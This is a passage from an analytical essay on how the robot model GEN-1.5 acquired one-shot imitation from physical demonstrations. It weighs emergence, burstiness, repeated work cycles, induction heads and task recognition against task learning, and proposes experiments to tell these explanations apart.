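A graph of one-shot success against the amount of pretraining or model size would show any threshold, but the company has published no such graph. It did plot next-action error against model size and computation for GEN-0. For GEN-1.5, the only one-shot success rate it reports is the 59% average from the pretrained model.

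The difference between the announced abilities of GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 is weak evidence that prompting began to work suddenly, because the two models differ in training, architecture and data. The company also says it tried prompts only after single-step fine-tuning had worked, and it has reported no prompting results for GEN-1. An earlier version of GEN-1.5 might have succeeded 20% or 40% of the time if anyone had prompted it. The number of fine-tuning steps needed fell from hundreds to tens to one, which suggests that fine-tuning, at least, became easier gradually.

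### Would a jump in success be real?

Even if a graph of success rates had a steep section, the underlying skill might have grown smoothly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about language models. Suppose that a model has to get L digits of a sum right, and that it gets each one right with probability p. If the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability

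accuracy ≈ p^L

As models grow, p may rise steadily while accuracy on long sums stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 models on arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the apparent jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

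Robot success rates work in a similar way. Opening a jar might involve five stages: reaching the jar, steadying it, gripping the lid, turning it and lifting it off. If one failure ruins the attempt, and the stages are independent, steady progress on each stage gives the following results:

| Success at each stage | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
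| 90% | 59% |

The last 10 points of improvement per stage add 26 points to the overall rate, while the first 10 add only 5. Small tests exaggerate the effect further. A robot that succeeds 3% of the time has about a three in four chance of failing all of its first ten attempts, so testers would probably conclude that it can't do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that small language models that had seemed incapable of arithmetic did better than chance on larger test sets. The formula is only a rough guide because real robots can retry a stage, but a pass-or-fail score alone is still a poor way to detect a sudden change.

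Later studies have found jumps that remain under better scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting weights. On an addition task, models of the same size often split into two groups by whether they could handle numbers longer than those in training. The split also appeared with a continuous error measure. As size increased, the chance that a model could handle the longer numbers rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sharp jump or a fairly straight line, depending on luck.

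Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the closest parallel to a physical prompt in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They followed language models with 14 million to 410 million weights through training, with ten random starts for each size. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence by copying from an earlier part of its context. The probability it gave to the correct answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). This jump came at a different time in each run, earlier on average in larger models, and never happened in some small models. It coincided with the model learning attention patterns, which determine which parts of the context it uses. Transplanting these patterns into the checkpoint before the jump recovered most of the improvement.

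It is unknown whether robot models behave like this. For language models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree on how unpredictable such leaps are. Still, these experiments make an abrupt change in GEN-1.5 plausible. They also mean that a second eight-month run, with different random starting weights, might acquire the ability at a different point in training. Repeating the run would be expensive, but training several smaller versions would give some idea of how much the timing depends on chance.

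The choice of horizontal axis matters too. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a proposal by Du and colleagues to compare models by pretraining loss, the error that training reduces, instead of by size. They found that some abilities appear once this loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. This axis would suit GEN-1.5 because the company already tracked held-out error through all three phases, and computation alone is hard to compare between phases if the architecture changed.

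For the vertical axis, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible and looking for internal signs of progress that precede the visible jump. With GEN-1.5, one could take two recordings of the same task, put the first into the context window and measure the next-action error on the second. Repeating this with a recording of a different task in the window would show how much the right demonstration helps:

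benefit = error with the wrong demonstration − error with the right one

If Generalist AI kept checkpoints from the eight months, it could calculate this for each one from existing recordings. The results would suggest gradual learning if the benefit grew slowly from the start, or an abrupt change if it stayed near zero for months and then rose within a few checkpoints. Robot trials on a few checkpoints from around the steepest rise could then show whether the success rate rose at the same time.

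## Why might next-action pretraining produce it?

Generalist AI writes that the reason the ability emerged from pretraining "is difficult to pinpoint" and offers two hypotheses about the data. One is that recordings of physical work are bursty and Zipfian, statistical properties that researchers have linked to in-context learning in language models. The other is that physical work repeats itself, and GEN-1.5 learned to detect a repeating pattern and continue it. The company has not published a test of either hypothesis.

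IoT Tech News repeats the two hypotheses, and 华尔街见闻 reports that the company has no definite answer yet. The company has two reasonable explanations for the ability but lacks the evidence to choose between them. Co-founder Andy Zeng raised a broader question in a talk at the robotics conference CoRL 2026, transcribed in 网易's *Generalist 联创 Andy Zeng：机器人学会即兴发挥，尝试独立解决问题* (2026). He showed a film in which researchers did unusual things with objects to see whether infants would copy them, and wondered what learning mechanism gives people this ability.

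### Bursty and uneven data

An item is bursty if it tends to recur several times in a short stretch and then stay away for long. A news report about an eruption might contain the word "volcano" ten times, and someone who reads it might not come across the word again for weeks. A Zipfian distribution describes how common the items are overall. If one ranks words from the most to the least common, the word at rank k has a frequency of roughly

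f(k) ∝ 1 / k^α

with α close to 1 in ordinary language. The tenth most common word then occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often.

A model gains little from memorising a word that appears only a few times in its training data. But if that word has just appeared, it will probably appear again soon, so the model can predict the text better by using the first appearance as a guide to the second. For very common words, it is better for the model to store what it needs in its weights. A model trained on bursty, Zipfian data therefore benefits from both memorising and using context.

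Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, on images from Omniglot, a collection of about 1,600 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight image-label pairs, then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. In the basic version, a character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels.

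The network could also copy the label from earlier in the sequence if the ninth character had already appeared there. In bursty sequences, three of the first eight images showed that character. Three others showed a second character, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most frequent label. In the remaining sequences, the researchers drew all the characters at random, so the first eight images rarely included the ninth character. The researchers varied the proportion of bursty sequences in training.

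Chan and colleagues tested separately whether the network could learn from context and whether it could recall what was stored in its weights. To test the use of context, they showed it two characters it had never seen, four times each, and randomly reassigned the labels 0 and 1 for every sequence so that the weights could not contain the answer. To test memory, they used familiar characters and left the one the network had to label out of the first eight images, so it could not get the answer from context.

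Networks trained on more bursty sequences did better on the context test and worse on the memory test. The networks also relied more on context when there were more characters to memorise, when one character could have several labels, and when the drawings of a character varied more. If all characters were equally common, the networks tended to do well on one test at the expense of the other. With a Zipfian distribution and α around 1, they could do well on both, at least for the common characters in the memory test. The architecture mattered as well as the data, because recurrent networks, an older design that passes information along one step at a time, did not learn from context on the same data.

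Huang and colleagues point out that a robot model has to learn during training how earlier teaching or experience should change a later action. The burstiness hypothesis is that ordinary work contains enough examples of this for a model to learn it.

### What would be bursty about a kitchen or a factory?

Physical work looks bursty. Someone who sets a table puts down six forks in a row and then handles none for hours. A factory worker may fit the same part several hundred times before switching to another. Some activities, such as picking things up, are also probably far more common than others, such as peeling pomegranates.

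Generalist AI could check this. It has already searched 1,891,392 scenes by their language descriptions to see whether the pretraining data contained anything like its dustpan experiments. It could sort these scenes into activities, rank the activities by frequency, and see whether they follow the formula. If there were 10,000 activities and α were exactly 1, the most common activity would account for about 193,000 of the scenes and the rarest for about 19. The top hundred would account for 53% of the total.

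One can also put a number on burstiness:

burstiness of an activity = P(it starts again within 30 seconds of ending) / P(it starts in a random 30 seconds)

A value of 1 would mean that doing something has no bearing on whether the person does it again soon. The 30 seconds matter because GEN-1.5 never received more than that at once. Putting down a fork takes a few seconds, so several repetitions fit into the window. Folding a fitted sheet takes longer than the whole window, so a model with a 30-second memory gains nothing when a second sheet follows the first. If burstiness is the cause, prompting should work best for short activities that people tend to repeat.

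The ten test tasks differ in how often people repeat them in succession. People often stack several cups or fold several sheets of paper, but they don't often unzip one pouch after another, and hardly anyone turns over a series of phones. The hypothesis therefore requires the model to have learned a general habit of using recent examples, which it then applies to tasks that people rarely repeat. Chan and colleagues' networks did this on a small scale when they passed the context test with characters absent from training. For GEN-1.5, success rates for each task would give a first indication. If the model did as well on the rarely repeated tasks as on cup stacking, either it learned a general habit or something other than burstiness is responsible.

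The analogy is also weaker for the many objects, such as a closed jar, whose appearance suggests what to do with them. Context adds little for these objects, whereas the labels in the Omniglot experiment were arbitrary, so the network could not work out a new character's label from its shape. Burstiness matters more for an object like a cup, which a person can stack, fill, wipe or put in a cupboard. What the person did with the last few cups is then a good guide to what will happen to the next one.

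### The ability can also fade

Later experiments with similar tasks found that networks sometimes lose in-context learning as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained networks for much longer on tasks they could solve either from context or from memory. Performance on a test of in-context learning rose and then declined, while the training error kept falling. Penalising large weights, a form of regularisation, helped preserve the ability.

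Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside such networks in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They found that a hybrid strategy competed with in-context learning and eventually replaced it. In this hybrid, the network recalled from its weights which label belonged to a character, but used the context to narrow down the possible labels. The two strategies also shared parts of the network, and in-context learning could develop quickly only because the hybrid was slowly building those parts. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They also used a simple mathematical model of the process to find a version of the task in which in-context learning appeared and stayed.

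*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the same pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A network can memorise the tasks in its training data or learn a general method that also works on related tasks. Memorising gives more accurate predictions on the training tasks, but when there are many of them, it is the more complicated solution and takes longer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time networks took to switch from the general method to memorising grew more than proportionally with the variety of tasks.

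GEN-1.5's data are probably varied enough for any such switch to be slow. Even so, these results mean that prompting did not necessarily improve throughout the eight months in which prediction error fell. The ability could have been stronger in the sixth month than in the eighth. It might also fade at different times for different tasks, starting with the most common, because the weights would soon contain everything the model needs for those. A robot trained on data with half a million cups might then rely less on a demonstration with cups than on one with an unfamiliar tool.

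### Repeated work as practice

A more specific hypothesis is that one-shot imitation comes from repeated cycles of work in the training data. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of a worker who tightens one screw and then usually has another to tighten. Predicting the worker's movements would repeatedly train a model to use one example of a job to carry out the next.

Suppose a packer puts one bottle in each box, and each cycle takes eight seconds. A conveyor carries each finished box away, so the current camera image doesn't show where the earlier bottles went. GEN-1.5's 30-second window can hold three full cycles and six seconds of the fourth. The model has to predict how far from the edge of the box the packer will put the next bottle.

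Suppose that packers differ in this habit with a standard deviation of b = 5 cm, and that each packer varies from one bottle to the next with a standard deviation of s = 1 cm. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the lowest average squared error that a model can reach after reading n earlier cycles is

error = s² + 1 / (1/b² + n/s²)

The s² term is the packer's inconsistency, which no model can predict. The other term is the remaining uncertainty about the packer's habit, and it shrinks as n grows.

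| Earlier cycles the model reads | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 cm² |
| 1 | 1.96 cm² |
| 2 | 1.49 cm² |
| 3 | 1.33 cm² |

Training therefore rewards a model for using the earlier cycles, and most of the improvement comes from the first one. With these numbers, one example reduces the error 97% as much as three do. Repetitive work would then train a model to learn a lot from one example, which is what a physical prompt requires.

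Earlier cycles help the model predict the next action most when workers differ from one another but each has steady habits. If every packer put the bottle in the same place, the model could memorise that place and ignore the earlier cycles. Those cycles would also be no help if each packer put the bottle somewhere different every time. Generalist AI's data from homes, warehouses and factories may well come from many workers with steady habits.

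Mistakes could have a similar effect. A person who drops a bottle, picks it up and tries again does the same job twice from slightly different starting positions, often within a few seconds. Trimming failed attempts from the recordings before training would remove these examples. According to 华尔街见闻, Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, an investor in Generalist AI, thinks the repetition and error recovery in human data are probably both key to GEN-1.5's abilities.

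Other robot models may have lacked this practice. Robot datasets often consist of separate episodes that each end once the robot has done the task, so a model trained on one episode at a time never has a second cycle in its context. This could be one reason that, as Paxton observes, developers often have to train specifically for prompting.

If GEN-1.5 has learned to continue cycles, a robot prompted to open one jar, with two closed jars in front of it, should open the first and then the second. Anyone with access to the model could test this in an afternoon. Generalist AI has seen something similar in models lightly fine-tuned only to place a single block in a single bowl, which sometimes went on to sort several blocks by color or category. This fits the hypothesis, but a general tendency to tidy up, learned from household recordings, would also explain it.

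### How a network can continue a pattern

Researchers have found a mechanism in language models, called an induction head, that continues patterns. A head is one of the many small units in a transformer that select information from earlier in the context. If the context contains item A followed by item B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, if a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" once, the induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears, even if the name was not in the training data.

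This takes two heads in different layers. The first attaches to each item a record of the item before it, so the position of "Lovelace" now also carries the information "comes after Ada". The induction head then compares the current item with these records. For a current position t, the weight it gives to an earlier position s is

w_s ∝ exp(q_t · k_s)

where q_t is a list of numbers that encodes the current item and k_s is one that encodes the item just before s. Their product is large when the two match. At the second "Ada", most of the weight therefore goes to the position of "Lovelace", and the head copies that word into the prediction.

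A robot's version would have to work with approximate matches, because no two camera images are identical. The current moment might be "gripper closed around a lid". The head would give the most weight to moments in the demonstration that followed a similar situation, and the model would predict a movement close to the weighted average of what happened there:

â ≈ Σ_s w_s a_s

Here a_s is the recorded movement at moment s. Under this formula, a twist in the demonstration leads to a twist now. A real network would combine such a head with thousands of other computations.

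*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads in 34 language models. It measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved abruptly, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't combine heads across layers to form induction heads, did not show the jump. When the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the jump came earlier and also appeared in one-layer models. In small models, disabling the induction heads removed most of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the jump and the induction heads appeared at the same time.

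Their measure is broader than one-shot learning, because later words are easier to predict for many reasons, such as knowing the topic. Results from larger models are more mixed. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that disabling a small proportion of induction heads brought two large language models close to chance on some abstract pattern tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models. Function vector heads compute a compact summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. The paper found that few-shot performance depended mainly on these heads, many of which began as induction heads earlier in training.

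A summary of the task would suit physical prompting better than copying would. A robot that retains "take the lid off" can do it with a jar of a different size, while one that looks up matching moments needs its situation to resemble the recording at every stage. The finding that one kind of head can develop into the other suggests how repeated cycles might lead to something more flexible than repetition.

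*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that language models can continue patterns beyond their training data, including sequences that have little to do with ordinary text. Generalist AI's co-founders Pete Florence and Andy Zeng co-wrote the paper, so the hypothesis builds on their own work. One test used grid puzzles, in which the model must work out a transformation from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The best model solved 85 of 800 puzzles when the grids were written out as numbers. The models kept part of this ability when the researchers replaced the numbers with randomly chosen tokens. They could also extend a series of numbers that described a simple robot movement.

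These models learned to continue text and could then continue movements without any gradient steps on movement data. So a model trained to continue ordinary work could plausibly continue a sequence that someone assembled by hand. However, 85 of 800 is only 11%, and a grid of numbers, unlike a robot's surroundings, doesn't change while the model works on it.

The closest thing to a direct test of the repetition hypothesis also comes from text. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2024) looked for pairs of phrases in the same context window that follow a similar template, such as two sentences that each give a country and its capital. Removing these pairs from the training data reduced the models' in-context accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for random removals. The drop remained when the researchers set aside word-for-word repetitions. Two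 cycles of a packer's work resemble such a pair because they share a structure without being identical.

### From the fourth cycle to a spliced demonstration

Unlike the packer's three cycles, a physical prompt can come from a different time and place than the task that follows it. For example, eight seconds of a person packing one bottle in a warehouse might be followed immediately by a robot's view of a table in a laboratory. Both hypotheses have to explain why the model can still imitate the demonstration despite the jump in time, the new scene and, in some cases, the change of body.

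**The cut in time.** Chan and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of unrelated images, so the networks learned from cuts throughout training. GEN-1.5 learned only from continuous recordings, so its prompts differ more from its training data than they did in Chan's experiment, which GEN-1.5's builders cite. Whether the cut between the demonstration and the robot's own attempt does harm depends on how the model uses what came earlier. A model could predict someone packing at a steady pace fairly well by repeating what happened exactly eight seconds before. It could still do this across the cut, but its timing would be off as soon as the robot needed an extra second to grip the bottle. A model that looks for a similar situation, as an induction head does, can continue from whatever point the robot has reached.

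Generalist AI's robots regrasp objects and recover from errors that don't appear in the prompt, so they must be doing more than replaying it on a delay. Slowing the prompt to half speed or adding a pause in the middle would be a simple way to test this further. The success rate should drop if the robot relies on timing, but hardly change if it matches situations. The company could also take an ordinary recording of repeated work, delete five seconds between two cycles and measure the prediction error after the cut. If the error returned to normal within a second, the cut would be a minor obstacle.

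Copying a position is enough as long as nothing in the scene moves. Suppose the laboratory box stands 20 cm to the left of where the packer's box stood. A model that copies the bottle's absolute position puts it 20 cm from the right place, a squared error of about 400 cm². Ignoring the demonstration entirely gave an error of 26 cm² in the example above. If the model copies the bottle's distance from the edge of the box, the error stays at about 2 cm².

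Training would favor copying such relationships if the objects moved between cycles. The model learns little about this from recordings of a factory jig that holds every part in the same place, but when a person clears a cluttered table, the arrangement changes with every object. This matches the finding that more varied drawings of the same character increased the use of context. It suggests that household recordings could contribute more to prompting ability than recordings of the most regular factory work, even though factory work is more repetitive.

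Two cycles in the same recording take place in the same room, even in a messy kitchen, so burstiness and repetition alone cannot explain how the model recognises a lid in any room. That ability must come from the breadth of the pretraining data, which contain a huge number of rooms. The most plausible account is that the model learns from repetition within recordings to refer back to earlier examples, and from variety between recordings to represent objects in a way that works across scenes. Prompts from a simulator support the second part of this account, because simulated images resemble the real scene much more in their objects and movements than in their pixels.

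With a handheld-gripper prompt, the change of body from person to robot is modest, because the person's gripper resembles the robot's. According to Zeng's account, reported by 网易, the team refined the device over several versions, starting from the idea of mounting a camera on a litter picker. People get used to wearing it in about ten minutes and can then rely on their reflexes. They push neighboring objects aside to make room for their fingers, or slide a book to the edge of a table to grasp it. The data therefore records these habits in a form that a gripper can reproduce.

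Demonstrations with bare hands are much harder to explain. In a repeated cycle, the same hands do the work both times, and the model receives the movements along with the images. In a bare-hand demonstration, the hands are not the robot's, and the model receives only the images. To learn from ordinary work how another person's hands relate to its own actions, the model would need recordings in which the wearer watches someone do a job and then does it too, for example when two people take turns at a bench. The data may contain such moments, but nobody has reported how common they are. A list of the tasks that worked would help explain the result. If the final state of the objects shows the goal in all of them, the model might be responding to the changed objects rather than to the hands.

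Neither hypothesis explains why the ability appeared when it did. The data for GEN-0 and GEN-1 came from the same kind of work and must also have contained repetition, yet the company has reported prompting only for GEN-1.5. The context window, the model's size, the length of training or chance could have determined when a tendency in the data became a usable ability.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

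Huang and colleagues propose a basic test for any system of this type: change only the demonstration and see whether the behavior changes accordingly. This would show how much of the 59% depends on the demonstration. The following experiments could then show where that ability comes from.

**Removing repetition.** To test whether repetition is the cause, one could train a model on every recording but hide the earlier cycles of a repeated activity while the model predicts the current one. A comparison model would have equally long, randomly chosen stretches of its history hidden. Both models would learn the same activities with the same amount of memory, but only the comparison model could use earlier cycles during training. If both responded equally well to prompts, repetition would not be the cause. Deleting all recordings in which an activity recurs within 30 seconds would be a less clean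 test, because it would also remove most of the factory work, and any decline could simply reflect the loss of factory skills.

**Varying burstiness.** Burstiness and repeated cycles usually occur together, since a packer who repeats a cycle also produces a burst of packing. But an activity can be bursty without being cyclical, as when a cook chops, stirs, chops, opens the fridge and chops again. One could train several models on different mixtures of irregular and regular recurrence, holding the total amount of each activity constant. If the irregular data produced the ability just as well, the model would not need cycles to learn it. One could also vary the overall frequencies of the activities from equal to strongly Zipfian, as Chan and colleagues did with their characters.

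**Comparing checkpoints.** If prompting grew out of continuing cycles, saved copies of GEN-1.5 from earlier in training should show the ability to continue cycles first. For each copy, the company could measure how much lower the prediction error is on the fourth cycle of a job than on the first, and how much more a spliced demonstration of the right task helps than one of the wrong task. If prompts began to help before the model could use earlier cycles, that would be evidence against the repetition hypothesis. The measurements would also show whether the prompting ability has started to fade for common tasks. If the copies still exist, this is probably the least expensive of the four experiments, because it needs no new training.

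Researchers could disable attention heads in GEN-1.5 to test whether the circuit that continues repeated cycles is also the one that uses demonstrations. They would first search for heads that, during a fourth cycle, put most of their attention weight on the corresponding moments of the first three. They would then replace the output of these heads with its average value and run the robot with and without a prompt. If the prompted success rate fell sharply while the robot remained just as good at tasks it can do without a prompt, the same circuit would be doing both. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much damage to expect from disabling any heads. Function vector heads would need a separate search, for heads whose output is similar for two demonstrations of the same task and different for demonstrations of different tasks.

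The hypotheses differ most clearly on these outcomes:

| Experiment | If burstiness is the cause | If repeated cycles are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hide earlier cycles in training | Prompts help less | Prompts help much less |
| Keep recurrence, but make it irregular | Prompts help as much as before | Prompts help less |
| Make all activities equally common | Prompting or memory gets worse | Little change |
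| Compare checkpoints | No particular order | Continuing cycles comes first |
| Disable heads that look back at earlier cycles | No clear prediction | Prompting gets much worse |

The first three require training new models, which would have to be small to be affordable. Small models might never succeed at a task from a prompt, whatever data they are trained on, so the comparison would have to use prediction error and several random initializations for each dataset.

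## Is the robot learning a new task or recognising one it nearly knows?

A robot that opens a jar after a single demonstration may have learned how to do it from that demonstration. Or it may already have been able to open jars, and the demonstration only showed it which task to do. Language model researchers call the first possibility task learning and the second task recognition.

The difference affects whether prompting can work for a job that GEN-1.5's pretraining never covered. Showing the job once may be enough if the model can learn new tasks, but if it only recognises tasks, whoever needs the job done will have to collect data for it.

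Generalist AI leans towards recognition, describing adapting the model with a prompt or a single gradient step as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". GeekPark similarly argues that a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds cannot teach a robot from scratch how to grasp, touch and control objects, so it can only convey what to do now.

That argument is convincing for motor skills, but a demonstration can teach something without teaching a new movement. A cook who can already chop, fry and stir may still learn a recipe by watching it once. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases for a robot that can already place objects. A demonstration might show it to use the left bin instead of the right one, which is a choice between familiar routines. It might combine a familiar color rule with a familiar order. Or it might show that each size of object belongs in a particular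 slot, a rule the robot has never encountered. The movements are the same in all three cases, but only the last requires the robot to infer a new rule.

### Recognition as a weighted average

Without a demonstration, the best prediction of the next movement averages over the tasks that a person might be doing. Adding a demonstration d changes the weights in this average:

p(a | h, d) = Σ_k p(a | k, h) · p(k | h, d)

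As before, a is the next action, h is the recent history and k is a possible task. On the recognition reading, the model's knowledge of how to do each task, p(a | k, h), comes entirely from pretraining. The demonstration affects only p(k | h, d), the probability of each task. If the demonstration and the current scene are related only through the task, Bayes' rule gives

p(k | h, d) ∝ p(k | h) · p(d | k)

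The first factor is how likely the task seems from the scene alone. The second is how likely a recording like d would be if someone were doing task k. Xie and colleagues proposed this account for language models, and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) builds on it.

Suppose a half-open pencil pouch lies in front of the robot with a banknote showing. The zipper tab is 3 cm to the left of the gripper and the note is 3 cm to the right. From pretraining, the model assigns a 70% chance that the task is to unzip the pouch and a 30% chance that it is to take out the money. Suppose also that each demonstration is 50 times as likely under the task it shows as under the other.

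| Demonstration in the prompt | Unzip | Take out money | Average next movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 1.2 cm left |
| Taking out money | 4% | 96% | 2.7 cm right |
| Unzipping | 99% | 1% | 2.9 cm left |

The money demonstration reverses the direction of the robot's action but does not improve its ability to grasp a banknote. The unzipping demonstration changes the robot's behaviour much less because the scene already suggested unzipping.

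A second demonstration of taking out money would raise the probability from 96% to 99.9%. Tong and colleagues show that, given enough demonstrations, the remaining error from confusing tasks shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the competing task hardest to distinguish from the right one. Unzipping and taking out money look very different, so one demonstration can remove much of the uncertainty. Loosening and tightening a lid look much more alike, so telling them apart may take more demonstrations.

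If a task had zero probability in pretraining, no demonstration could make the model select it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The model might still be able to do the task in pieces. Tong and colleagues consider a long task that is absent from pretraining but made up of familiar subtasks. A model that is given a plan can avoid the problem by carrying out one subtask at a time, although errors accumulate and one weak step can spoil the result. They do not address how a model would find the plan. Generalist AI's chained pouch prompts also gave the model a plan, because the operator broke the task down by choosing the two recordings.

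The formula also allows for cases between recognition and learning. If k ranges over a short list of familiar jobs, the model is recognising. But k could also include an adjustable quantity, such as how far from the edge of a box a packer places each bottle. A model that can infer any distance from one example could reproduce a distance that no worker in its data ever used, and most people would call that learning. So it is more useful to ask which features of a task GEN-1.5 can take from a demonstration than whether it is learning or recognising.

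### Evidence from language models

Researchers faced the same question about language models after GPT-3. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review for the model to label. In 2022, Min and colleagues studied prompts in which the labels were wrong. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their study as finding that models rely mostly on the format of the examples and the set of possible labels, rather than on which label goes with which input. The examples identify the task as sorting reviews by sentiment, which the model can already do.

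Later work found this was only part of the explanation. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three families of language models on many classification datasets. Task recognition alone gave reasonable performance, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning, the ability to learn an input-to-label mapping absent from pretraining, appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples.

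To measure recognition, *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives each example a random label from the correct set, so whatever a model still gets right must come from what it already knew. Chan and colleagues' context test instead used new characters and reshuffled labels to measure only learning from the examples.

The two abilities also seem to depend partly on different components. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for each. Removing the recognition heads destroyed the models' ability to recognise the task, while removing the learning heads mostly made their answers less accurate. The paper classes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, as a form of task recognition. If GEN-1.5 uses something similar to follow demonstrations, that would modestly support the recognition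 reading. However, the learning heads mattered more when a model had to write freely instead of choosing from fixed labels, and robot movement resembles free writing more than labelling.

There is a similar debate about audio models. *AudioICL-Bench* (2026) argues that most earlier successes with prompting were consistent with recognition, because they involved tasks such as transcribing speech or identifying a language, which the models had seen often in pretraining. GEN-1.5 may likewise have recognised its ten tasks, which included opening jars and stacking cups.

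Pan and colleagues' results suggest investigating this by varying the number of demonstrations. Google DeepMind's *Video models are in-context learners* reports that the error rates of two video-generating models fell steadily across many tasks as researchers added examples. Three 5-second demonstrations would take up only half of GEN-1.5's context window, so Generalist AI could plot how the model's error rate changes over the first few. A second demonstration could also help a model that merely recognises tasks, as it did slightly in the pouch example. But further demonstrations should soon stop helping such a model, so continued improvement would be better evidence of learning than one small gain.

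### How new were the ten tasks?

Generalist AI writes that its test tasks "were not engineered into the pretraining data beforehand", and that it prompts the model without regard to what that data contains. This rules out a deliberate attempt to prepare the model for the test, but the data may still include the same tasks. If people opened a jar once every hundred hours, half a million hours of recordings would include 5,000 jar openings.

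Some of the ten tasks are probably more familiar than others. People fold paper and stack cups in ordinary life but rarely brush a cube into a bowl, although sweeping crumbs onto a plate involves much the same movement.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, which presents a rival robot model, states that other recent work on in-context learning, including GEN-1.5, largely covers tasks that are short or already in the training distribution. GEN-1.5's tasks are clearly short, since its demonstrations last at most 12 seconds. It is plausible that they were also in the training distribution, but Skild AI offers no analysis of Generalist AI's data to support this and has a commercial interest in the comparison.

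Skild AI also quotes the Nvidia robotics researcher Jim Fan, who argues that with enough data, many behaviors need no demonstration. A model can pick up an unfamiliar object because its training data included similar scenes. Whether in-context learning truly works therefore depends partly on how much the test differs from the training data.

A task can also be new in several ways. Opening an unfamiliar jar is a new instance of a familiar task. Opening it with a different gripper is a familiar procedure on a new body, and putting a coin inside before closing it may be a new sequence of familiar steps. Huang and colleagues recommend defining novelty by the relationship the robot has to learn, because a task labelled "held out" can differ from training in any of these ways. They also warn that when a company does not disclose its pretraining data, it remains uncertain whether a task is new,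 even if experiments show that the robot relies on the demonstration.

### What the improvisations add

GEN-1.5's most inventive behavior might seem to show that it is learning a new task. In the main example, Generalist AI fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl, then replaced the brush with other objects. Given a banana, the robot laid it crosswise against the table and pushed the block into the bowl bit by bit. Given a dustpan, according to GeekPark, it instead used its other hand to push the block onto the dustpan, then lifted the dustpan and tipped the block into the bowl.

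Other lightly fine-tuned versions also went beyond their demonstrations. One lifted the paper off the bowl, and some sorted blocks without being asked. When a Lego brick stuck to the robot's fingertips, the robot pulled it off with its other hand. A version fine-tuned for ten gradient steps on twisting the lid off a jar could also open unfamiliar cups and bottles.

These results, including all the tool-use examples, came from fine-tuned models, so they are not evidence of what a one-shot prompt can do. Generalist AI reports that prompted models can also improvise.

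The dustpan scooping and the unrequested sorting also fit recognition. The demonstrations never showed a robot scooping with a dustpan, so the robot could not have learned that movement from them. They showed a goal, a block in a bowl, and the model drew on its pretraining for another way to reach it. The sorting might be a recognition error. Putting one block into one bowl could be the whole task or part of a more general one, tidying up the blocks. If tidying was common in the pretraining data, the model could give it a high probability.

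The dustpan result could still involve combining familiar skills in a new way, which would be more than choosing a stored routine. Two further trials would help show where the behavior comes from. Running the pretrained model in the same scene without fine-tuning would show whether it scoops up blocks anyway. Prompting it with a single brushing demonstration would then show whether one example is enough to elicit the behavior.

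### What a search by description can miss

Generalist AI reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no one in the pretraining data used a dustpan in this way. The closest matches in its search of 1,891,392 scene descriptions bore little resemblance to the task. In a typical search of this type, a language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and a program ranks the scenes by how similar their lists are to that of the query:

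similarity(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two lists. The score is close to 1 when the descriptions have similar meanings.

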